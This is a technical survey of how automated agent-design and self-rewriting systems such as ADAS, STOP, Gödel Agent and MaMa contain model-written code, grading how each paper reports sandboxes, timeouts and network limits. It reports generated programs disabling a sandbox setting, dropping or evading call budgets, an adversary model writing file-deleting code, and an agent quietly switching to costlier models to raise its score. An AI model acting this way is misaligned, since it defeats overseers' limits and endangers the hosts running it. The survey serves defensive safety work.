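# Containment practices in agent design search and self-improvement studies

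## What code does an automated agent search run, and what can contain it?

In an automated agent search, a language model writes the program for an AI agent, a computer runs that agent on test tasks, and the score influences the next program the model writes. Researchers have built such systems since about 2023. Some produce new agents, while others have a coding agent rewrite its own code. In both cases, the computer runs software that no person wrote, often thousands of times. Containment means any measure that limits what this code can affect, or for how long, whether or not the code behaves well.

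In this literature, an agent is a language model together with the code that lets it plan, use tools and work through a task in several steps. That code, called the scaffold, consists of prompts, tool functions, memory, and the loop that controls when to call the model again and when to stop. An agent search changes the scaffold but not the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) call the scaffold a harness and include in it the sandboxes, permissions and logs that confine and record the agent's work. By that definition, a system that can rewrite its whole scaffold can also rewrite its own limits, unless someone keeps those limits outside the scaffold.

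In an agent search, a meta agent writes or edits other agents, which are called candidate agents while the search runs and scores them.

### One iteration, step by step

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) presents an algorithm simple enough to trace by hand. One of its test domains is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

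Each iteration starts when the controller, an ordinary program, sends the meta agent a prompt. The prompt contains a description of the domain, a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python, and an archive of earlier agents with their scores. The meta agent (GPT-4 in these experiments) replies with three text fields: its reasoning, a name for the new design, and the source code of one Python function called `forward`. Before any generated code runs, the controller prompts the meta agent twice more to check the design for novelty and mistakes.

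The controller runs the candidate agent by calling the new function on each validation question. The function calls a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, to work on the puzzle. For ARC, the researchers required agents to answer with code, so GPT-3.5 writes a small program for the transformation rule. One tool function in the framework runs that program on the example grids and returns feedback, and another runs it on the test grid to get the answer. This task code is separate from the candidate's own code, because a different model writes it while the candidate is running.

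If the candidate crashes, the controller passes the error message to the meta agent, which repairs the function, and the evaluation runs again. The algorithm allows up to five repairs. The candidate then enters the archive with its score.

A search can also run commands that the meta agent issues for itself, though the meta agent in ADAS issues none. A meta agent with a terminal could read files, edit source code and run tests before any candidate exists. Hu and colleagues note that their meta agent is itself an agent, and they propose as future work that a search should improve it too. If such a design used a coding agent as its meta agent, sandboxing only the candidates would not contain the meta agent's own commands.

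The pieces of code need quite different permissions. A program that recolours a grid needs no network access and no files beyond its own. A candidate agent has to reach its language model. A meta agent that edits code needs write access to that code. A single sandbox for all of them has to grant every permission that any of them needs.

### How many runs that makes

The ARC search ran for 25 iterations. It scored each candidate on 20 validation questions, and did so five times over to average out the randomness in the model's answers:

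$$25 \times 20 \times 5 = 2{,}500 \text{ candidate runs,}$$

before any repairs. Hu and colleagues also ran every discovered agent on 60 held-out test questions, again five times each, which adds another 7,500.

Task code multiplies the number of executions again. The paper prints the source code of the best ARC agent. The agent requests five initial programs and tests each on the examples, refines each surviving program three times with a test after every refinement, then runs one final program on the test grid. That is up to $5 + 15 + 1 = 21$ executions of task code per question, or 2,100 over the 100 runs of a single validation. The same code makes up to 41 model calls per question, so scoring this candidate once takes about 4,100 paid calls. The experiment is small, with grids no larger than five by five.

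### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox is an environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside, and the host is the machine that runs the sandbox. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the protection of the host, and the systems the model can reach over the network. Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for weak isolation on another.

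The weakest arrangement for protecting the host is to load generated code straight into the controller's own process. The code then shares the controller's memory and permissions, so it can read passwords and access keys, overwrite the scoring function or delete the user's files. An infinite loop stalls the whole search. An error handler catches ordinary crashes, but there is little other protection. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its Inspect evaluation software, distinguishes tool calls, which may run in the main process, from the shell commands or Python code they launch, which very often need an isolated environment.

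Running the code in a separate process with a timeout prevents it from stalling the search. The operating system gives the process its own memory, a crash affects only that process, and the controller kills it after a fixed number of seconds. But the process normally runs under the same user account as the controller, so it can open the same files and network connections, and it can delete a directory well before any sensible timeout. It may also start other processes that keep running after the controller kills it. Inspect has a comparable setting, "local", which runs tool code in the same file system as the evaluation. AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts this setting to evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

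Containers are the next step up, and Hu and colleagues list them among their safeguards. The US standards agency NIST (2017) classes containers as a form of operating-system virtualization. The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages files, memory and devices for every other program. In a container, it gives a group of processes its own view of the file tree, the process list and the network. Code that deletes everything it can reach then deletes the container's files, and the researcher starts a fresh copy. Docker, which makes the most familiar container software, notes in *Isolation layers* that all containers share the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel could let code escape. Careless settings can also let code out. A container protects very little if it runs with full privileges or has the host's home directory attached.

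Engineers disagree about whether a container is enough for code that a model wrote. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies*, a technical guide, attributes most incidents to misconfiguration and rules out containers for untrusted code from external sources. AISI offers Docker as the easy starting point and provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. AISI's position seems to suit a puzzle search with 2024 models better, because the likely accident there is a mistaken file operation rather than a kernel exploit. The guide's stricter advice is hard to dispute for a model that is skilled at breaking into computers.

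A container with a filtered kernel interface provides an intermediate level of isolation. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, start processes and so on, and Linux has several hundred of these calls. Linux's seccomp filter can reject those a workload doesn't need. The gVisor sandbox goes further by handling most calls in a separate program, so few reach the host's kernel. Both reduce the amount of kernel code that hostile software can probe. Neither prevents harmful use of permitted calls, so a program allowed to write files can still wipe every writable directory it can access.

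A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called the hypervisor divides the physical hardware between it and the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. Docker uses small virtual machines of this type for its agent sandboxes. An agent can still reach outside the virtual machine through whatever the owner deliberately connects. In Docker's product, for instance, an agent can call tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools over a standard protocol. Local MCP servers run on the host, outside the virtual machine, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted parts of the host.

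### Files, connections and budgets

Sandboxed code usually needs some files from the host, which the operator supplies through a mount that makes a host directory visible inside the sandbox. A read-only mount is an easy way to protect scoring scripts and source data because it stops the code from changing them. However, the code can still read and copy files in the mounted directory, including a hidden answer key or a file of passwords.

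Blocking outbound connections stops code from contacting other machines, whether to send data out, download programs or attack a server. Few operators can block everything, since a candidate agent has to reach its model, often through an intermediary. So most setups permit some destinations and refuse the rest. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, documents one such scheme for Hawk, its evaluation platform. At the "strict" level, users must name each permitted host exactly, and Hawk rejects patterns such as `*.example.com`. Users can also cut a single service, such as the scorer or a hidden test set, off from the network. But the strict level also accepts a lone asterisk, which METR says gives the sandbox access to the internet.

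Even with network limits, code may misuse its connection to any permitted host, and it can gather a good deal of information from its environment. When AISI blocked all external access except its own proxies to language models, an agent inside still identified the organization and worked out the operator's full name.

Resource caps limit how much a program can consume. A memory limit stops a runaway program before it uses up the host's memory, a storage limit keeps it from filling the disk, and a process limit stops a program that copies itself without end. Model calls need a separate spending cap because they run on someone else's computer, where a local memory limit has no effect. A candidate that makes 4,100 calls in one evaluation can become expensive just because of a badly written loop. AISI places a layer between its researchers and the model providers for auditing and cost control.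 Caps do not stop a destructive command that stays within them, and such a command may use almost no memory, time or money.

All these limits depend on where the program that enforces them runs. A trusted controller is code outside the agent's reach that runs the search, enforces the limits and records the scores. AISI builds Inspect this way, keeping the software outside the sandbox and sending commands in. AISI also considers that future agents may try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

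### Reviewers and warnings

Anthropic separates supervision, which watches what an agent does, from containment, which limits what the agent can do. Human review is a form of supervision, and its value depends on when it happens and whether the reviewer notices the problem.

A person who reads a program before it runs can stop it. This is feasible, though tedious, for the candidates in the ARC search, because there are only 25 functions, or at most 150 versions if every function needed all five repairs. Hu and colleagues argue that agents written as code are easier to inspect than other designs. That is fair for the candidates, but not for the task code, which appears during the run, in up to 2,100 executions for a single candidate. The reviewer can read the logs afterwards and reject a bad agent, but this does not restore any files the code has deleted.

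A warning in a public code repository tells users that the software executes untrusted, model-written code, so they can set up their own sandbox. The warning does not restrict the code itself, so someone who skips it and runs the program on a laptop is as exposed as if there were no warning.

### Three harms

The most immediate harm is damage to the host, such as lost files, leaked passwords, a full disk or altered scores. AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern in agent evaluations. Sandboxes, read-only mounts and resource caps address this kind of damage directly.

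Generated code might harm other people's systems by flooding a website with requests, publishing a faulty software package or breaking into a server. Even the strongest virtual machine protects only the researcher if its internet connection is open, so preventing these harms depends almost entirely on network rules.

Adopting a flawed agent causes harm more slowly. The agent runs safely in its sandbox and scores well, and then someone puts it to use outside. No sandbox prevents this, because a person releases the agent, either directly or through an automatic rule. Wei and colleagues distinguish keeping a candidate in an archive from promoting it into the software that later tasks use, and the danger comes from promotion. A workaround that was harmless for one team can spread to teams with different permissions or data. Restoring the old version may also come too late. In robotics, it changes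 future commands but does not repair an injury, and in a clinic, it does not bring back a missed treatment window.

A good score is weaker protection against this than it looks. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for accepting a revision with a stated level of confidence. Suppose a search compares at most $K$ candidates with the current agent in each of $T$ rounds, using $m$ freshly drawn, independent tasks every round. Let loss run from 0 to 1, let $\Delta$ be a candidate's true average loss minus the current agent's, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the difference observed on the $m$ tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparison satisfies

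$$\Delta \le \hat\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The rule is to accept a candidate only if the right-hand side is below zero. With the ARC settings of one candidate per round, 25 rounds, 20 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.79, so a new agent would have to beat the old one by about 79 percentage points. Asking each question five times does not help, because the bound depends on the number of distinct tasks. ADAS also drew a single validation set for the whole search, which violates the assumption of fresh tasks.

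This is a severe worst-case bound. Hu and colleagues claimed no such guarantee, and they did check their agents on held-out questions. The more basic problem is that loss on a puzzle benchmark counts only wrong answers, so an agent that solves every puzzle but deletes a directory along the way gets full marks.

### Four grades of reporting

Comparing studies requires knowing what each team did, which the usual terms don't describe precisely. In shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer complains that people call both Docker containers and virtual machines "isolated", although the two have different boundaries and fail in different ways. METR's "strict" level is similarly ambiguous, since the label alone doesn't specify whether the internet is open.

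The evidence for each containment measure gets one of four grades. A measure is *described* if the authors report using it and give details, such as the type of sandbox, the directories it can see or the time limit in seconds. It is *asserted* if they say they used it without giving details, as in "we ran all code in a secure environment". It is *recommended* if they only advise others to use it. A publication is *silent* on a measure it never mentions.

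Each measure is graded separately, so a single study can receive different grades for a timeout it describes, a sandbox it only asserts, and network access it does not mention. A high grade does not imply strong protection. A fully described timeout on an ordinary user account provides less containment than a virtual machine mentioned only briefly, and a team that does not mention network access may well have blocked it.

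## What did ADAS and later agent design searches report?

Hu and colleagues describe their safety measures in a short paragraph in the discussion section of the ADAS paper. They report that they ran all generated code in containers, carried out manual inspections to rule out harmful behavior, and put warnings in their public code repository.

The container claim is broad, since "all generated code" in the ARC search includes both the candidates and their task code. But the paragraph gives almost no details. It doesn't specify the container software, the directories the code could see, any time or memory limit, or any rule for network access. None of the paper's ten appendices, which cover prompts, framework code, experimental settings, costs and similar topics, is about containment. The grade "asserted" fits better than "described", because the sentence would be equally true of a locked-down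 container and one with the researcher's home directory attached, though one could argue for "described" because a container is a type of sandbox.

Whatever its settings, a container around a candidate agent could not have blocked all network access, because the candidate has to query its model. In the framework that Hu and colleagues print, a candidate creates an `FM_Module` object for each role it needs, and that object queries an OpenAI model. The querying code is therefore part of the same Python program as the code the meta agent wrote. That program normally needs an access key, which generated code could in principle read and use to run up charges. The framework also retries requests blocked by OpenAI's rate limit, waiting longer each time, so a badly written loop would slow down at the limit but not stop.

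The manual inspections are also "asserted". Hu and colleagues do not specify who inspected what or, most importantly, when. Their published algorithm has no step for human inspection between the meta agent's two rounds of self-review and the validation run. Either people inspected the candidates after they had run, or the search stopped at a point that the algorithm leaves out. The self-review does not replace human inspection, since neither of its two prompts mentions deleted files, network requests or any other harm.

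### Why Hu and colleagues expected no malice

Hu and colleagues consider overtly malicious code highly unlikely in their settings and with their models, but they worry that a model might write destructive code because it lacks the ability or alignment to avoid it. They cite a 2020 study that looked for malware source code in public GitHub repositories and a 2021 paper that evaluated language models trained on code.

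The judgment seems right for those settings, because every task was a question with a single answer, the meta agent had no terminal, and its prompt asked only for new designs with higher scores. But it covers only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on puzzles and exam questions. The future work that Hu and colleagues propose would change most of these conditions, with multi-step tasks in complex environments, search engines among the building blocks, and agents that continue to change after deployment. Anyone who builds such a system, or runs the old one with a much stronger model, would need to justify the judgment again for that setup.

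They also say their practices are consistent with established safety standards, and name SWE-bench and Voyager as examples. SWE-bench (2024) is a benchmark in which a model tries to fix real problems from GitHub projects. Voyager (2023) is an agent that writes programs to act in the game Minecraft.

SWE-bench is a fair precedent for part of what ADAS runs, the small programs that solve ARC grids. The controller runs these programs and checks their output, much as SWE-bench's evaluation software runs a project's tests. That software can run the tests in a Docker container, but this may have nothing to do with containing an agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, gives the example of Agentless, whose model never executes arbitrary commands and which uses Docker only to run SWE-bench's tests. ADAS's candidate agents are different from code under test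 because they need a live connection to a model while they run. Voyager is harder to judge as a precedent, because the game world limits what a character can do, but the program that steers the character runs on a computer outside the game.

The phrase "established standards" also overstates the agreement on containment. *Inside the Scaffold*, which includes agents from the years after ADAS, found no common approach to isolation among them. Five of the agents rely on Docker containers as their main safety mechanism. Another, mini-swe-agent, runs each command in a fresh shell process without a container, and one agent has a second language model judge whether the first model's actions are safe.

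### What the ADAS repository shows

In the README of the ADAS code repository, Hu and colleagues instruct users to create a conda environment, install some Python packages, store an OpenAI key in an environment variable and run a script called `search.py`. A conda environment keeps one project's Python packages separate from another's, but it is not a sandbox, and code inside it can open any file the user can open.

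None of these steps sets up a container, and it is unclear from the README whether `search.py` starts one itself or runs the generated function in its own process. The setup steps don't mention Docker or similar software, which a script that starts containers would normally need. This is weak evidence that `search.py` doesn't start one. If the script runs the function in its own process, the generated code can read the OpenAI key and alter the scores.

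The missing step does not contradict the paper, because Hu and colleagues may have run the whole script inside a container, which would leave no trace in the repository. This would protect the host from both layers of generated code. It would not protect the scores, because the controller and the candidates would share the container.

So the warning is the only one of the three measures that an outsider can confirm from the README.

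### From fixed parts to free Python

A search space is the set of designs a search can reach, and it largely determines how much there is to contain. Hu and colleagues chose Python because it is Turing complete, which means it can express any computation. In theory, a search over Python programs can therefore find any possible agent.

Because Python is Turing-complete, no general method can tell whether any given program will stop, so a search over unrestricted code needs a time limit. But most of the danger comes from the libraries Python programs can import, which can delete files, start other programs and open network connections. A Turing-complete language without those functions could do little more than waste processor time and memory.

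Some searches change much less than an agent's whole program. PromptBreeder rewrites an agent's prompts without changing its workflow. GPTSwarm (2024) treats an agent as a graph in which each node is a model call with its own prompt, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the connections. Hu and colleagues consider it a limitation that such methods keep components like tool use fixed. For containment this is an advantage, because the search cannot give an agent a new way to act on the computer.

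Choosing among ready-made modules lies between these cases and free code. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, place AgentSquare (2025) among the searches that recombine modules. To see what this does for a reviewer, suppose that a design has four slots and that people have written ten modules for each slot. The search can then reach

$$10^4 = 10{,}000 \text{ designs,}$$

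but a reviewer only has to read $4 \times 10 = 40$ modules. If none of them can delete a file, no combination of them can either, provided the code that joins them adds no powers of its own.

Modules that are harmless alone can still be harmful together, for example when one reads a private file and another posts text to a website. The benefit also lasts only while people write the modules. If a model can add new ones during the search, the reviewer again faces code that no one has read.

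*Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a related approach, in which the search generates programs from a grammar, a set of rules for combining components, instead of having a language model write them. The motive is efficiency, as more than 20% of ADAS's search attempts produced invalid candidates in the paper's analysis. Invalid candidates also matter for safety, because a program with faulty logic, unlike one with a syntax error, can start running and may do a lot before it fails. *AutoRAS*, a framework for designing agent systems that withstand attacks, also avoids free-form code. It builds each system from a sequence of symbols that encode how the agents connect and what they do.

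AFlow (2025), like ADAS, searches a relatively unrestricted design space. According to *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026), both define an agent system as a Python function, so a candidate can contain anything Python allows unless something outside it intervenes. El and colleagues describe ScoreFlow (2025) as training a model to generate a new multi-agent system for each query. A person could inspect the trained generator's past output, but there is no single finished design to approve before use.

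This report does not grade AFlow, AgentSquare, GPTSwarm or ScoreFlow on isolation, limits or review, because the form of a design doesn't show how researchers ran it. For the same reason, it does not grade MaAS or AgentBreeder, two other searches from 2025.

Narrow search spaces may reduce performance. Hu and colleagues compared ADAS with OPRO, a method that optimizes only prompts. On a set of math problems, the agents from ADAS answered 53.4% correctly and those from OPRO 30.6%. On reading comprehension, ADAS scored 79.4 out of 100 and OPRO 69.1. The gaps on science and general knowledge were about two points, within the margin of error. OPRO also searches differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search space. Still, it helps explain why researchers want to search over unrestricted code.

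### A risk without a measure

El and colleagues ran searches of the ADAS type, in which a model, the meta agent, writes each agent as a program. To test whether the meta agent learns from earlier designs, they varied which agents they showed it before it wrote the next one. In the "cumulative" setting they showed it every earlier agent, as in ADAS. In the "parallel" setting they showed it only the seven agents of a starting library, and in the "evolutionary" setting the seven best agents so far. They ran each setting three times on each of four benchmarks, for a total of $3 \times 4 \times 3 = 36$ searches.

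In a two-sentence safety section, El and colleagues warn that the unchecked generation and execution of complex systems may present safety risks, and that people can hardly audit or control such systems before deployment. They don't discuss sandboxes, time limits, network access or human review of the generated code in the main text, so a reader who wants to repeat the experiment can't learn from it what precautions to take. The team may still have taken precautions, and the detailed configurations are in an appendix.

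One of their results bears on containment, although they do not discuss it in those terms. When the meta agent sees every earlier design, a dangerous behavior in one candidate can spread to later ones through the prompt. This can't happen in the parallel setting, where the prompt contains only the starting library. The separation did not hurt performance. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the best agents scored 55.9 on held-out questions in the parallel setting, 55.2 in the evolutionary one and 52.2 in the cumulative one. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the first two are effectively tied, but these figures give no sign that a search needs its whole archive in the prompt.

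The gains from running all this code were also modest. The best agent from the starting library averaged 49.0, about three points below the cumulative search. El and colleagues calculated that a generated agent became cheaper per correct answer after about 15,000 questions on two of the benchmarks, and never did on the other two. If a task gains so little from free-form code, not running the search is the simplest way to avoid the risks.

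### Safer designs, and the search that produces them

Hu and colleagues mention safety as something that a search could optimize, though ADAS itself optimized only performance. Nöther and colleagues take up the idea in MaMa. A meta agent proposes a system of several cooperating agents, and a second model, the Meta-Adversary, tries to make the system cause harm by rewriting the instructions of one of them. The meta agent sees the strongest attacks and revises the design. Formally, it looks for a design $a_\beta$ that solves

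$$\max_{a_\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,q(\tau_\beta) + \eta\, s(\tau_\alpha)\,\right] \quad \text{subject to } a_\alpha \in BR(a_\beta).$$

Here $\tau_\beta$ is the record of a normal run and $q$ is its quality score. $\tau_\alpha$ is the record of a run under attack and $s$ is its safety score, weighted by $\eta$, which Nöther and colleagues set to 1. $BR(a_\beta)$ is the set of the adversary's best responses, the altered versions of the design with the lowest expected safety.

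MaMa's designs became safer. In a simulated software company, attacks with a set target succeeded about 25% of the time against MaMa's design, compared with about 47% against a system with two common guardrails.

This concerns the agents that come out of the search. The search itself also ran a great deal of risky material. Each of its 25 generations included 10 normal runs and 25 attacks, so one search came to

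$$25 \times (10 + 25) = 875 \text{ runs,}$$

and in 625 of them one agent had instructions to do harm. A MaMa design is more orderly than an ADAS function. It consists of a list of agents, a list of tools and a graph that shows which agents can communicate. But the meta agent, GPT-5.1, may write new tools as Python functions, and it may also write the Python function that selects which agent acts next. Arbitrary code can therefore enter through two doors.

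Nöther and colleagues describe one limit on the runs, a cap of 50 tool executions and messages. They introduced it to discourage overly complex designs. It offers little protection against bad code, because a tool that deletes a thousand files or never finishes counts as one execution.

Nöther and colleagues come closest to describing isolation in the Meta-Adversary's prompt, where they assure the model that the tests take place in a "controlled and simulated environment", so it need not worry about real-world effects. This is poor evidence of how they ran the experiment, because the assurance is addressed to a model that might otherwise refuse. They chose Qwen3 for this role because other models' refusals got in the way. The assurance may well be accurate, since the environments emulate a booking service, a newspaper and a personal assistant with a banking tool, and presumably no real money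 moved.

The risk is harder to dismiss in the software company setting, because one of its tools runs code written by the agents. Nöther and colleagues report that the Meta-Adversary generated and executed code that deletes all files on the user's device. They list their server's processors, memory and graphics cards, but do not explain what "the user's device" was, what separated it from the server, or whether and how the search was isolated.

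The same attack shows why a narrow search space isn't enough: the damage a search can do also depends on what the system's components can do. The Meta-Adversary's search space was very narrow. It could only replace one agent's instructions, and could not write tools or change the graph. It still produced destructive code because the system included a tool for running code.

A safety score in the objective does not keep bad designs out of the search either. MaMa borrows AFlow's rule for choosing which earlier system to revise next. With $n$ systems in the archive, system $i$ has the probability

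$$P_i = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\gamma (r_i - r_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\gamma (r_j - r_{\max})}},$$

where $r_i$ combines its quality and safety scores, $r_{\max}$ is the best score so far and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. The first term gives every system a minimum chance, however unsafe it is. Nöther and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3, so with 25 systems in the archive the minimum is $0.3/25 = 1.2\%$ per draw. This is sensible for exploration, since a poor design may contain a good idea. The guardrails are also part of what the search can edit. The meta agent's prompt lists deleting an agent among the permitted changes, and that agent could be the one that checks the others.

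Nöther and colleagues rated 50 random runs by hand to test whether the models that score quality and safety agreed with human ratings, not as a check before execution. In their impact statement, they judge the risk of the Meta-Adversary helping real attackers to be minimal, because an attacker would first need to be able to rewrite an agent's instructions. They do not discuss the risk to the computers that ran the search.

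*Evolution Under Fire* (2026), another search for safer agents, gives far more detail. A model also writes candidate code, but a trusted controller handles model access, scoring and stored data. Each candidate makes its model calls through the controller, so it needs no connection of its own to a model provider. It receives descriptions of the tools but not their code, and only the benchmark software executes tool calls. The system rejects candidate files that contain symbolic links, which redirect a program to another location, and paths that lead out of the permitted directory. Each run allows 16 steps and 16 model calls, including calls made by any helpers the candidate creates. The best ARC agent from ADAS, which makes up to 41 calls per question, could reach that limit before it produced an answer.

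## What did the first self-rewriting programs report?

In ADAS, people wrote the search procedure, and it stays the same throughout the search. A year earlier, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a system that rewrites part of its own search procedure, which they described in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*.

That part is the improver, a program that takes a piece of code, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers wrote a short first version, the seed improver. Since an improver is itself a piece of code, it can work on its own source. With $L$ for the language model, round $t$ of the process is

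$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u, I_{t-1}, L), \qquad \hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

Each task in the set $D$ consists of a starting solution $s$, which is a program, and a scoring function $u$. An improver's score $\hat u$ is the average score of the solutions it produces for these tasks.

The main task was a puzzle in which the solution has to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the string's positions contains an odd or even number of ones, and a few labels are wrong. Average performance on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. One GPT-4 improver was also tested on a different problem, 3-SAT, where it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the seed.

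### How STOP ran its code

STOP runs two layers of generated code, the improvers and the solutions they propose. Each round of the main experiment took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls.

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues say they evaluated the generated code with a "minimal function" that helped with debugging and blocked some undesirable libraries. The only one they name is `multiprocessing`, Python's standard library for starting additional processes. They also used multithreading libraries to set timeouts, which were two seconds for the bit puzzle. They don't mention a container, a virtual machine, a network rule or a person who read the code before it ran.

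The timeout is graded "described". The library block barely meets that grade because the paper names only one library, and the paper does not mention isolation from the host or network access. Neither reported measure protects files. Python also has no supported way to kill a thread from outside, so when a thread-based timeout expires, the controller often just stops waiting while the code keeps running in the background.

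It is unclear how isolated the generated code was from the controller. The scoring functions printed in the paper execute the solution's text directly, with access to the program's global variables. But Zelikman and colleagues note that they showed these versions to the model and ran different ones. The whole experiment may also have run inside a container that they didn't mention.

### Budgets that disappeared

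The improvers had budgets for model calls, answers per call and uses of the scoring function. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce these budgets, most generated programs kept to them at first. But programs that ignored the budgets scored better, so the search selected them. If breaking a limit raises the score and nothing outside the program enforces the limit, selection will favor programs that break it, even if no model is trying to gain resources.

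Zelikman and colleagues had written some budgets into the seed improver, but the model often left them out of its revisions for "simplification". The researchers then moved the budgets into the description of the scoring function, which the improver was not supposed to edit, and gave the improver access to the language model through a software object that counted its calls. In at least one case, the model wrote an improver that tried to create a new object with a larger budget.

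The scoring was also vulnerable. An early scoring function for the bit puzzle counted the predictions that matched the labels and divided by the number of test strings. Some code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the reported accuracy exceeded 1000%. Python's numerical library probably compared every entry of a column with every entry of a row, which makes 400 comparisons for 20 test strings instead of 20. If half of them match by chance, the "accuracy" is $200/20 = 10$, or 1000%. A sandbox would not have prevented this, since the code returned its answer through the proper channel. A bug that turned 60% into 70% would be harder to notice than an impossible percentage.

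### The sandbox setting

To measure how often a model would remove a safety measure, Zelikman and colleagues added a setting to the seed improver that had the scoring function run code in a sandbox, and turned it on. They then asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each for 10,000 independent improvements of the seed improver. In a second version, they added a comment beside the setting telling the model not to change it.

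They searched the text of the resulting programs, without running any of them, for two strings, one that switches the setting off and one that calls `exec`, a Python command that runs text as code. They counted a program with either string as unsandboxed.

| Unsandboxed programs (95% interval) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| With the warning | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

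For GPT-4, this is 42 programs in 10,000 without the warning and 46 with it. The difference is not statistically significant for either model, so the experiment gives no evidence that the warning backfired. A rough 95% interval for GPT-4's change runs from a drop of 0.14 percentage points to a rise of 0.22, so the warning could still have prevented up to a third of the cases.

A rate of 0.42% sounds small, but a search generates many programs and a single bad one can delete a directory. If each new improver independently had this chance of being unsandboxed, the probability of at least one among 100 would be

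$$1-(1-0.0042)^{100} \approx 34\%,$$

and among 1,000 it would be over 98%.

The researchers also read the plans that the model wrote alongside its code and found nothing openly malicious. When the model commented on removing the sandbox, it cited efficiency or a similar reason. In one example, GPT-4 proposed ranking all new solutions outside the sandbox, then testing only the best few inside it. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but it is worthless as a safety measure because any harmful solution would already have run.

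### What a string check counts

Zelikman and colleagues say in their abstract that they measured how often the generated code "bypasses a sandbox", which is too strong. They measured how often a model wrote text that looks like a bypass. They add that one of the examples could delete files "if" the setting worked as suggested, so there may have been no functioning sandbox.

The check can overcount because the string might appear in a comment, in a function the program never calls, or in a program that crashes before reaching it. Zelikman and colleagues concede that such code may never run but still consider its presence a breach of good practice. The table also counts the two strings together, so it is unclear how many of GPT-4's 42 programs switched the setting off and how many only contained an `exec` call.

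The search can also miss cases. It requires an exact match, so an extra space next to the equals sign would defeat it, as would passing zero instead of "False" or storing the value in a variable first. It also covered only one of the Python commands that run code. Zelikman and colleagues say that the simplistic ways current models disable the sandbox are easy to detect. That seems right for the programs the search found, but there is no way to tell from the search how many it missed.

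The models are OpenAI's versions from March and June 2023. GPT-4 produced unsandboxed code about three and a half times as often as the weaker GPT-3.5, but two models are too few to establish a trend. It's unclear from these rates whether a newer model would follow the comment more faithfully or find more ways to make a program faster by weakening its safeguards.

### A request and a barrier

The more lasting lesson, whatever the rates, is that the model controlled whether the sandbox was on, because the setting was part of the code it was asked to rewrite. The setting and the comment beside it were therefore only requests to the model.

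A barrier, by contrast, is enforced from outside the program. Suppose the controller starts every generated program in a container whose configuration the program can't change. Even if the model deletes every mention of a sandbox from the improver, the program still runs in the container. How often models remove the setting would still be interesting, but the host's safety would no longer depend on it. Several later systems enforce their limits this way.

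If the improver shares a process with the scoring function, generated code can replace that function in memory, even when the setting is hidden from the model. The budget-counting object in STOP had a similar weakness, because the improver could try to create another one.

### Gödel Agent

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) centers on monkey patching, which is replacing code in a running process. The agent's name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the change is an improvement. Gödel Agent relies on test scores instead of proof.

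Its code has a policy $\pi$, which solves the tasks, and a learning procedure $I$, which revises the policy. In ADAS, $I$ is fixed. In Gödel Agent, both change:

$$\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g),$$

where $r_t$ is the latest score and $g$ is the goal in the prompt. The agent reads its current code from memory, tests its policy, writes new code over the old, and then calls its own improvement function again. A change takes effect without a restart, so there is no natural pause in which a person or a controller could inspect the new version.

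The agent has tools for running Python and Bash, the standard command line on Linux. According to its prompt, it has "unrestricted access to modify logic, run code, and manipulate the environment" and may install external libraries. The prompt also includes a request not to change the interface of any function, the same kind of request as STOP's sandbox setting.

Removing a tool from an agent that writes its own tools does not necessarily remove the ability the tool provided, so shortening the tool list is not a reliable containment measure. When Yin and colleagues removed the code-running tool, accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 64.2% to 57.1%. They consider this a minor effect and explain that the agent can build such basic functions for itself.

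The experiments covered four benchmarks, with six independent runs on each and at most 30 iterations per run, for a maximum of $4 \times 6 \times 30 = 720$ iterations. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and the finished policies used the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers report using the 30-iteration limit as a resource cap, but the algorithm they print has no counter, so it is unclear whether the cap sat outside the code that the agent could rewrite.

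Yin and colleagues also tested a version without constraints, which reached 90.6% on the math problems. They found that the gain came mainly from the agent turning to stronger models, such as GPT-4o, without being told to. They had restricted the standard version for a fair comparison with other methods, not for safety, but the result is still a case of a self-rewriting agent obtaining a more expensive resource because it helped the score.

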